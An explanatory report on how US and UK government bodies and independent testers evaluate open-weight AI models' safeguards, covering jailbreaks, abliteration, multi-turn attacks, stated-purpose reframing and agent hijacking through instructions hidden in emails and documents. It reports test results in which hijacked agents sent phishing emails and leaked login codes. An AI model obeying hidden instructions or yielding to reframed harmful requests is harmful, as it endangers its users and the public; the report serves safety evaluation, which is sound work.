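# Government testing of open-weight AI models: what it shows about where safety guardrails fail

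## Open-weight models, their guardrails and the public bodies that test them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer publishes its weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run and change it. The weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts and that together determine the model's output for a given input. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights private and gives customers access through a website or a software connection.

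Government bodies in the United States and the United Kingdom now test open-weight models and publish results. They measure what the models can do, for instance in cyber offence, and how well their guardrails work. A guardrail, or safeguard, is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Results for open-weight models need careful reading because a downloaded copy includes only the guardrails built into the model, not those in the service around it.

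### What publishing the weights does

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access to AI models, from models that no outsider can use to models released with all their code and training data. In between, a developer may let people use a model through an app or an API (a connection through which other software sends it requests), and may also let customers train their own version, without releasing the weights. A model is open-weight if people can download its weights. Many people call such models "open source", though most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences, as Meta does with its Llama models.

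Users of open-weight models gain independence from the developer. They can run the model on their own machines without sending sensitive data to anyone, adapt it to a language or trade that the developer neglected, and study its internal workings. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, also counts permanence as a benefit, because a provider cannot change or retire a model that somebody else is running.

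A released model also cannot be recalled, because each download is a complete working copy outside the developer's control. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take the files down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone has kept or re-posted. The host of a closed model can fix a weakness for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version, and people who prefer the old one will keep it.

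A test result is therefore most useful to a developer before release. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced its model GLM-5.3 but said it would delay the public release by about two weeks while it completed security assessments and strengthened the safeguards, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters.

### One harmful request, two routes

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a program to break into a company's network. A closed service with a full set of guardrails first checks the user's account. The provider may have already banned the user, or may reserve its strongest cyber functions for customers whose identity it has verified. An input filter, which is separate software that screens prompts, may then block the request before it reaches the model. If the request gets through, the model itself may refuse because its developer trained it to decline such requests. If the model answers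 anyway, an output filter can withhold the text or cut it short. Finally, the provider can monitor for patterns across many conversations and suspend the account days later.

Some services run more of these layers than others. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, encountered several when it tested four closed chatbots in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, records refusals, removal of information and suspended accounts, all of which the testers eventually got around. A suspended account indicates a guardrail outside the model, since a model's weights don't control who can log in.

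Now suppose that the same person downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a rented server. The prompt goes straight to the model.

| Guardrail | Level | Closed service | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | System | Provider decides who gets in | None |
| Input filter | System | Provider runs it | Only if the user installs one |
| Trained refusal | Model | Present | Present until someone alters the weights |
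| Output filter | System | Provider runs it | Only if the user installs one |
| Monitoring | System | Provider can review use and suspend accounts | None by the developer |

The middle column of levels follows a distinction used throughout the government tests, between model-level and system-level safeguards. A model-level safeguard is a guardrail trained into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests. A system-level safeguard is a guardrail around the model, such as a filter, an account check or a monitor, and it exists only where the host runs it. Developers sometimes publish filters alongside their weights, but users can leave them off. According to AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, these filters still have some value, chiefly against accidental harm and unsophisticated misuse, and as ready-made parts for companies that build products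 on the model.

Filtering the training data is a model-level safeguard that, like trained refusal, remains in place after a model is downloaded. A developer can remove dangerous material from the data so that the model never learns it well. A model protected this way might accept a harmful request but answer it badly, so a test that counts only refusals would miss the protection.

Companies also commonly host open-weight models for their customers, an arrangement that falls between the two routes. Z.ai, for example, planned to offer GLM-5.3's most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users. That check can work on a hosted service, but not on a copy running on someone else's server. The guardrails a user encounters therefore depend on who runs the model, and a test result applies to the arrangement the testers used.

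### Ways around a guardrail, and ways of testing one

A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging input so that a model gives help it would otherwise refuse. It does not change the model's weights and can work on both closed and open-weight models.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on selected data, which changes its weights. Most of it is ordinary and useful, as when companies adapt general models for legal drafting or medical note-taking. But it can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse requests. Researchers have tried to build models that resist this, but UK AISI judges that the fine-tuning methods developed for this are still easy to undo.

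Abliteration means editing a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse. The name combines "ablation" and "obliteration". The result is a new set of weights, so one person can do the editing and everyone else can download the edited model. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Some of these listings may well be variants of the same original model.

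Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately search for inputs that make a system fail. A benchmark puts a fixed list of requests to every model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, uses both methods. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI gave the model a fixed list of 30 malicious cyber requests. It also ran an automated red-teaming program that searched for attacks tailored to each model. These attacks hide instructions in the emails or documents an AI agent reads.

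Evaluators usually score a model on a list of harmful requests by its compliance rate, the share of requests it answers instead of refusing. CAISI describes its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because they cover prompting alone. In a tampering test, the evaluator alters the model's weights or internal activity before measuring what it will do.

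### The public bodies

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the US Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and, according to NIST, was re-established as CAISI in June 2025. Its website now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The change follows a September 2026 executive order that told federal agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "AI". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order has been followed unevenly. The July 2026 assessments of open-weight models carry the name CAISI.

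According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI's mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The mandate also covers foreign systems, including possible hidden malicious behaviour in them. CAISI needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased closed model. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, from May 2026, reports more than 40 completed evaluations and notes that developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI can test an open-weight model without the developer's help, as it did when it downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud-based servers.

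UK AISI does similar work. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that it tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its access to closed models also depends on companies' cooperation. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had given the institute test models without guardrails and unreleased prototypes of its safeguard systems. UK AISI measures the capabilities of open-weight models and also does safety research that requires access to their weights. It sometimes tests models jointly with CAISI, its American counterpart. On July 23, 2026, the two bodies published an assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose weights were due out by July 27. They could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted (CAISI, 2026).

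GAO has long run covert tests at the request of Congress. Its *Investigative Operations* (2007) describes a team, created in 2005, that probed federal agencies without warning them. In 2026, GAO investigators used the same approach on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, the developers did not know about the tests, so the investigators had to test the services with their guardrails running. The tests did not include a self-hosted open-weight model, but they show how a complete service behaves, which CAISI's tests of downloaded weights cannot do.

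The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act lets the Commission evaluate these models and request access to them for that purpose. Bengio and colleagues note that companies that sign the accompanying code of practice commit to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the Office.

### Four senses of locating a failure

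When a model gives harmful help in a test, there are at least four ways to describe where its guardrails failed. Each requires different evidence, and one does not imply another. For example, finding that a model's guardrails are weak on biology does not show which layer failed to block the answer. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 illustrates all four, partly through what it omits.

Testing by subject shows which kinds of request get past a model's guardrails. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately on cyber and biology requests. The model refused most of the malicious cyber requests but answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did. A set of thirty cyber requests, covering activities from planning attacks to evading defences, can support a conclusion about malicious cyber requests in general but provides little evidence about any single activity.

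**Framing** tests keep the subject the same and vary the wording or the attack. CAISI gave its cyber requests a plainly malicious purpose, because defenders and attackers often need the same technical help, and then repeated them using the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model. It also gave GLM-5.2 ten long tasks that required it to develop a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), and the model never refused them. CAISI takes this to suggest that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with cyber offence when nothing in the request is overtly malicious. That seems plausible, but the tests differ in more than framing, since the cyber requests were single questions and the exploit tasks ran for up to 300 turns with tools. To isolate the effect of wording, a tester would have to give the model the same long task with and without a stated malicious purpose.

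A guardrail can fail in the model's trained refusals or in the system around the model. CAISI added no filters when it tested GLM-5.2, so every refusal had to come from the model. It tested the American models with their public system-level safeguards on, so either the model or those safeguards could have blocked a request. The comparison fairly reflects what users encounter, but it does not establish which developer trained the more robust refusals. To determine that, a tester would need to run the same requests on the closed models with the filters off.

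**By component.** The finest sense identifies which part of the network, such as a particular layer of its internal calculations or a pattern of activity, is responsible for the refusal or its absence. Prompts and answers alone cannot identify that part. Hurel and colleagues distinguish black-box access, in which an evaluator sees only outputs, from grey-box access, which gives a limited view of internal activity, and white-box access, which includes the weights, architecture, training data and development records. Publishing the weights gives every tester a large part of white-box access, though usually not the training data. CAISI had GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers, but its safeguard tests worked through prompts, left the trained refusals in place and included no abliterated version. Its assessment therefore provides a good deal of evidence about subject and framing, and some about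 layer, but none of its tests could trace a failure to a component.

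## What government tests of unmodified open models have found

CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, about three weeks after Z.ai released the model, and published it on July 17. It judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release, with cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. Weak guardrails on such a model matter in practice because it can do some of the work they are meant to prevent. CAISI also described its methods in enough detail to show what each result is based on, which helps in interpreting its shorter reports on models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

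### The copy that CAISI tested

CAISI ran the downloaded weights of GLM-5.2 itself. It chose the FP8 version, which stores each weight in 8 bits, over the 16-bit FP16 version because Z.ai seems to serve FP8 to its users. Storing weights in fewer bits, called quantization, saves memory but makes them less precise. CAISI followed Z.ai's recommended settings, including the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's request) and the maximum amount of reasoning before each answer.

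CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a set of graduate-level science questions and a 2026 mathematics competition to rule out errors in its setup and check that quantization had not significantly degraded the model. These checks measure capability, but quantization could in principle change how readily a model refuses requests without affecting its science scores. CAISI reports no comparison of refusals between the quantized and FP16 versions. The difference is probably small, but anyone who runs the FP16 version is using a slightly different model from the one CAISI tested.

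CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 on Z.ai's own service or on other companies' hosting services. It warns that tests of those services could give different results, especially for security and safeguards. Results could differ because a host can add filters or write its own system prompt. The findings apply most directly to an unmodified downloaded copy run as Z.ai recommends.

### Malicious questions and sensitive questions

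Each of the 30 malicious cyber requests was a single question, to which the model gave a single answer. CAISI keeps the set private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the questions. It used language models to judge whether each answer fully complied with the request. It also used a rubric for each question to calculate the percentage of relevant keywords in the answer.

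The two scores can differ. A model asked for malicious code might reply with a general account of how such code spreads, which is not a refusal but gives little help. CAISI added the measure of detail because a jailbroken model may respond without providing anything useful.

GLM-5.2 fully complied with only a low percentage of the cyber requests, even when CAISI used the public jailbreak that worked best against it. That jailbreak also tended to reduce the relevant detail in the answers. CAISI does not explain why, but a jailbreak may surround the question with so much other material that the model answers a vaguer question than the user intended. A test that counted only answers and refusals could score a jailbreak as a success even if it made the model less helpful to an attacker. Keywords are only a rough guide to usefulness, because a confused answer can contain the right terms and a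 good one can use others.

CAISI describes its biology questions as sensitive, keeps them private and does not state how many there are. GLM-5.2 answered them less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison, but much more often and with more relevant detail than the American models. As with the cyber requests, public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The scores measure compliance and detail but not accuracy, so they do not show whether the answers would have helped anyone.

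The cyber and biology sets differ in more than subject, which weakens the evidence that GLM-5.2 has stronger guardrails on cyber than on biology. The cyber requests state a malicious purpose, whereas CAISI calls the biology questions only sensitive. A student or a vaccine researcher might have good reason to ask a sensitive question, and a developer might want the model to answer it.

The gap between GLM-5.2 and the American models is better evidence about biology because CAISI asked them all the same questions. But a lower compliance rate is not always better, since a more cautious model may also refuse harmless biology questions from legitimate users. CAISI did not report how often each model did this.

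### Exploit development with tools

CAISI tested longer work with ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. The benchmark has 41 tasks in all, each built around a recent flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model works as an agent, taking many steps and using software tools. It receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. When CAISI uses ExploitBench to measure capability, it scores progress on 16 markers, from reaching the vulnerable code to executing arbitrary code.

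For the safeguard test, CAISI instead counted how many messages the agent completed, out of a maximum of 300, before the model refused or a safeguard blocked further use of the tools. This count can capture a guardrail that intervenes after the agent has done part of the work, which a record of answers and refusals would miss. GLM-5.2 did not refuse at any point in the ten tasks.

The model that declined most of the malicious questions worked on every exploit task, and the published results do not show why. The difference in wording may be one reason, and training may be another. If Z.ai mainly used single questions to train the model to refuse, the refusals might not carry over to long sessions in which the model reads files and runs programs.

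GLM-5.2's missing refusals may also be a deliberate policy by Z.ai, since security teams write exploits to find out how serious a flaw is and whether a patch holds. The consequence for misuse is much the same. Attackers have little reason to state a malicious purpose, so a guardrail that responds mainly to stated purpose gives limited protection against careful ones.

UK AISI also found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber tasks. It gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and ran both through simulated attacks on computer networks. The institute was measuring capability, so it treated refusals as an obstacle and did not report a refusal rate. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but a few repeat attempts were enough to get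 past those refusals.

That detail is a reason to be cautious about tests that put each request to a model only once. Suppose a model refuses a certain request four times out of five, and each attempt is independent. A single attempt will usually be refused, but a user who tries five times has about a two-in-three chance of getting an answer.

GLM-5.2 did not refuse, but it scored lower than leading closed models. CAISI reports that it captured 21.4% of the available markers on the full ExploitBench, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber work. The gap it measured through most of 2025 was six to ten months. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models' abilities, because it made no special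 effort to improve their performance.

How much an attacker could do with an unrestricted model also depends on cost. UK AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with either of the two closed Claude models it used for comparison. Someone using an open model can therefore afford more attempts, which partly makes up for a lower success rate.

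### Instructions hidden in an agent's data

Users jailbreak a model to get harmful help from it, but in agent hijacking the user is the victim of an attacker who hides instructions in data the agent reads.

CAISI tested this in a simulated workplace with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. It used 31 publicly available attacks, four malicious tasks and three places to hide the instructions. For each combination of model, task and hiding place, it chose the attack that worked best on a development set of scenarios, then measured that attack on a separate test set. Using a separate set keeps a lucky choice of attack from inflating the result. CAISI does not mention taking this precaution in its jailbreak tests.

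None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then ran its automated red-teaming program, which tries one candidate attack after another and keeps the best so far. It ran the program five times, always on the same malicious task and with the attack hidden in the same place. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more candidate attacks than the other open-weight models did, but fewer than the American closed models.

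The difference between the two results is a reason not to treat the zero as proof of immunity. Developers have had the best chance to train against public attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest, hosted by the security company Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. An evaluator who tests a robust model only with old attacks that beat weaker ones may therefore learn little about it.

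Hijacking test results apply to downloaded copies of a model better than refusal test results do. A person who wants harmful help can remove the refusals from their own copy. But an outsider who tries to hijack a model by hiding instructions in an email can't change the user's copy, and the user has no reason to weaken its protection against hijacking. The user might still weaken it by accident when fine-tuning the model for another purpose.

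The GLM-5.2 tests bear on the four senses of location as follows.

| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 | What it helps to locate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 malicious cyber questions | Refused most | Subject |
| The same questions with the best public jailbreak | Refused most, often with less detail in the answers | Framing |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered much more often than by American models | Subject |
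| Ten exploit tasks | Never refused | Framing, mixed with length and use of tools |
| Public hijacking attacks | None succeeded | Framing |
| Automated hijacking attacks | More resistant than other open models, less than closed ones | Framing |

All six results also belong to the model layer, and none to a component.

### Closed models with filters, open models without

CAISI tested the American models in two configurations. To measure capability, it used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards switched off, so that blocked requests would not hide what the models could do. For the safeguard and hijacking tests, it used GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus as released to the public, with those safeguards on, including classifiers (filters trained to recognise particular kinds of content) where the developer had set them up. CAISI ran the open-weight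 models, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, without added filters.

The comparison fairly shows what users encounter, but it is misleading about how well the developers trained their models to refuse. In a hypothetical case, an American model would answer 40 of 100 sensitive questions without its filter, but the filter blocks 35 of those answers, so the test records five. An open-weight model that answers 30 of the questions then looks six times as permissive, even though it refuses more often than the American model would without its filter.

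CAISI already had versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards turned off. It could have separated the effect of those safeguards from the models' own behavior by asking these versions the cyber and biology questions too, unless its agreements with the developers ruled that out.

Comparisons among the open models don't have this problem, so GLM-5.2's lower compliance on biology questions reflects a difference between the models themselves. That is useful to a company choosing an open-weight model to build on.

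CAISI's comparison probably understates the gap between closed and open models for someone determined to misuse them, because the assessment includes no figures for GLM-5.2 after its owner has removed its refusals.

### Earlier assessments of DeepSeek and Kimi models

CAISI had released five reports on Chinese open-weight models by August 2026, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. The reports vary widely in scope, and two include no test of guardrails against harmful requests.

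| Model | Report | Copy tested | Guardrail tests reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Weights run locally | Malicious requests with a jailbreak; hijacking |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Method as for DeepSeek | None |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | CAISI's own deployment | None |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | CAISI's own deployment, in FP8 | Cyber and biology questions; exploit tasks; hijacking |
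| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Hosted model, before the weights came out | Refusals during cyber capability tests |

The DeepSeek evaluation produced the most striking results. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely, on average, to follow malicious instructions hidden in their data. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login credentials. The announcement presented the results as a contest between American and Chinese AI, but that framing does not change the measured gaps.

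A secondary account, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), reports that under public jailbreaks DeepSeek complied with 95 to 100% of requests and the American models with 5 to 12%. In one hijacking task, DeepSeek R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. The 95% figure does not quite match CAISI's 94%, perhaps because the two cover different models or sets of requests. Just Security, also a secondary source, reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams.

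Ticong also writes that CAISI tested the models by running their weights locally. That can be true of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss but not of GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are private. Because gpt-oss is an American open-weight model, a separate result for it without filters would be a better guide than the American average to how well refusals learned in training can hold up on their own.

The differences between the DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 results are a reason not to treat Chinese open-weight models as a single group. Just Security's description of Chinese models' safeguards as "consistently weak" fits DeepSeek's performance in 2025 and GLM-5.2's conduct on exploit tasks, but GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber questions even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The two assessments may have used different requests, so subtracting one rate from the other would be unreliable.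 CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 appears potentially more robust to hijacking and jailbreaking than the other Chinese open-weight models it evaluated.

CAISI's next two reports covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, and DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking for political censorship and for its skill in cyber work, software, science and mathematics, and found it a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The DeepSeek V4 Pro report covers capability and cost, and concludes that the model lagged about eight months behind the frontier. Neither report includes a jailbreak, refusal or hijacking result, but that does not mean the models passed such tests. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4's guardrails two months later, when it needed models to compare with GLM-5.2.

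### Tests in several languages

In CAISI's censorship tests, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when it answered in Chinese, but only 7% in English. This shows that a tendency acquired in training can vary with the language of the prompt. Refusing to help with an attack is a different behavior, but a trained refusal might vary in the same way. CAISI does not report GLM-5.2's compliance by language.

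The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a 2025 exercise in which government institutes jointly tested two open-weight models: Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. Participants translated prompts across ten languages and produced 6,000 new ones. They also tested Mistral Large on more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 agentic cyber tasks.

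The institutes ran the exercise mainly to find a common way to test safety in many languages, and they compared the judgements of language-model graders with those of human annotators. This comparison matters for any compliance rate based on automated grading, because a grader that mistakes polite evasions for compliance in one language will overstate the model's compliance in that language.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a later joint exercise that extended the approach to agents. Participants translated English tasks on fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information into eight other languages, and native speakers checked the translations. Two language models graded the results instead of one, and human annotators again checked their judgements. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 used model graders for its compliance scores but reports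 no comparable check by humans.

### Kimi K3 before its weights came out

UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations against a simulated network. They report no tests using malicious chat questions, biology questions or jailbreaks, so they give no compliance rate to compare with GLM-5.2's.

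UK AISI and CAISI tested a hosted model but do not state who hosted it or whether the host ran any filters. Whatever guardrails were present, including the model's own trained refusals, did not stop these tasks. The same would probably happen with a downloaded copy, provided that Moonshot published the same weights and the host's instructions had not made the model more willing than usual. A block would have been harder to interpret, because either the model or something around it could have been responsible, and the block might not have carried over to a copy on a user's own server.

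Kimi K3 was also more capable than GLM-5.2. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models, which were tested with their system-level safeguards off. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the completed run does not show how reliably the model could attack real corporate networks.

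UK AISI had said it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro once the weights were available. Moonshot has since released them, but UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, whose latest entries date from October 26, 2026, lists no such follow-up. The October entries include a study of open-weight protein models, which are specialised biology tools. The study found that filtering dangerous material out of the training data was effective, though the safeguard may not survive fine-tuning.

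### Two ExploitBench scores for the same model

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment, but 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3, published six days later. Rounding does not account for the gap, because The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the second figure as 24.4%. Both reports describe the same 41 tasks, and the joint report does not mention the earlier score or explain the difference.

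Chance could explain the difference, but it's not very likely. CAISI gave an uncertainty of 0.9 points for the first score. If that is a standard error, like the uncertainties in CAISI's charts, and the second score is about equally uncertain, chance would produce a difference of three points or more about one time in fifty.

A change in the test setup seems more plausible, though this is a guess because the joint report does not give the settings for the second run. For the first, CAISI used its own implementation of ExploitBench, limited each task to 300 messages and switched on an option called AutoNudge. Small choices like these can change a score by several points. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10% worse in mathematics without a formatting instruction supplied by Z.ai, and UK AISI found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability.

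Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and leads GLM-5.2 on either figure, but the discrepancy changes the size of its lead. The lead is about eight points using the joint report's score for GLM-5.2 and almost eleven using the score from CAISI's earlier assessment.

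## Independent tests of the same kind of model, and where they disagree

Nonprofits and security companies also test open-weight models, and they have measured things the government bodies left out, such as whether a model will help with terrorism and the effect of a long conversation. Some of their results seem to contradict CAISI's. Several of these testers sell security products or compete with the developers whose models they test, so it matters who paid for each test.

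### The same request with a different stated reason

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to keep terrorists from using online services, piloted its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in 2026. It put text questions to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. It used no jailbreaks, follow-up questions or repeat attempts after a refusal. The questions covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse in its taxonomy. The organisation paid for the pilot itself, but it has an interest in the outcome because it argues for public benchmarks built by specialists, which it offers.

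Each request came in three versions with the same technical content. One had a stated harmful purpose, one had no particular purpose, and one had a benign reason, such as research. The models complied with 17% of the requests with a harmful purpose and 42% of those presented as research.

Since only the stated reason changed, the difference must come from the framing. Isolating the effect of subject would likewise require comparing different subjects under the same stated reason. CAISI's cyber and biology questions differ in both subject and stated reason, so their results are hard to compare.

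If Tech Against Terrorism used the three versions equally often, each rate is based on about 800 responses, and a gap of 25 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. But each model gave only about 90 responses, or three or four for each kind of misuse, which is too few to conclude that a particular model is weak on a particular subject.

Tech Against Terrorism sees the effect of framing as a structural weakness in how developers have built guardrails. Part of the effect is surely intended, since developers want their models to help real researchers and a model cannot check who is asking. The 25 points are better understood as what a malicious user gains, on average, by lying about the purpose of a request.

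The rates also varied by subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security (avoiding detection), agentic planning and autonomous operations. Tech Against Terrorism suggests that developers built guardrails around the questions they expected. Developers may also have left some subjects open on purpose, because journalists and dissidents need advice on avoiding surveillance too. Comparing subjects gives weaker evidence than comparing framings, because nobody can write requests about explosives and surveillance that differ only in subject.

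The models fully refused 57% of the requests. In another 15%, the model opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the full content, which Tech Against Terrorism calls hedged compliance. A grader that looked only at the opening lines would count those responses as refusals and report a rate of 72%. In hedged compliance, the failure comes after the model has flagged the request as dangerous, so training it to spot dangerous requests better would not have stopped the answer.

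Tech Against Terrorism ran equivalent web searches and compared the results with the models' answers to judge whether the answers were useful. It found that about a third of the answers gave real help beyond an ordinary search. Fifteen of the 27 models gave such help at least once on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

Two of the 27 models were versions of open-weight models from which third parties had removed the trained refusals. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. If the pooled rates include these two models, those rates overstate how often the other 25 complied. If the two also complied about 95% of the time whatever reason the user gave, the other 25 would have complied with about 11% of the openly harmful requests and 38% of the research versions. The effect of framing would then be slightly larger than the published figures suggest.

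Falcon3, an open-weight model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic's Claude came out safest, with the Chinese company MiniMax's model close behind. Tech Against Terrorism concludes that the main divide is not between open and closed models. This conclusion is tentative because the sample included only four closed models, and it applies to single questions with no attempt to get around a refusal.

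### An old jailbreak on a new model

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro direct requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused all of them, so it would have had a perfect score on a test that used only direct requests. The researchers then tried three attacks, which succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every subject they tested.

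The attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of effort. The quickest had a success rate of 100%, compared with 99.6% for each of the others. Someone had written the quickest one for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared it on social media, and Struppek and colleagues used it unchanged. DeepSeek could therefore have found this weakness before release by trying a jailbreak that was already public. The times are specialists' estimates, and a beginner might need longer to devise an attack, but reusing a published one takes little skill.

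The old jailbreak needed only the text a user types. The other two also needed control over parts of the input that an ordinary chat window doesn't expose. Anyone who uses DeepSeek's API or runs a downloaded copy has that control. Struppek and colleagues ran all their tests through DeepSeek's own API, so whatever filters the company had on that service did not stop the attacks either.

In CAISI's tests, public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. In FAR.AI's tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding when jailbroken. CAISI counted relevant keywords in answers to harmful requests, while FAR.AI measured the model's performance on tasks in those fields. The results may differ because of these measures or the jailbreaks used, rather than the models. Still, evaluators should not assume that a jailbreak makes a model less useful to an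 attacker.

### One prompt or a whole conversation

All three of FAR.AI's attacks had very high success rates, but they do not show how much a model's resistance depends on the length of the exchange. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models with both single-prompt attacks and attacks over several turns of conversation. Each model received 1,024 single-prompt attacks. One language model played the attacker, and another judged whether each attack had worked.

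The team works for Cisco and ran the tests with AI Validation, a product Cisco sells. The team says one purpose of the study was to show the value of professional security products. Cisco benefits if open-weight models look unsafe without extra protection, though that does not make the figures wrong.

| Model | Success of single-prompt attacks | Success of multi-turn attacks | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
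| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% | 4.2 times |
| Llama 3.3-70B (Meta) | 16.7% | 87.0% | 5.2 times |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 12.7% | 86.2% | 6.8 times |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% | 4.4 times |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 6.4% | 54.2% | 8.5 times |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Z.ai) | 7.4% | 48.4% | 6.5 times |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 6.4% | 39.7% | 6.2 times |
| Gemma 3-1B (Google) | 15.3% | 25.9% | 1.7 times |

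On average, 13% of the single-prompt attacks succeeded, compared with 64% of the multi-turn attacks. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as twofold to tenfold, but their figures give a range of 1.7 to 8.5 times.

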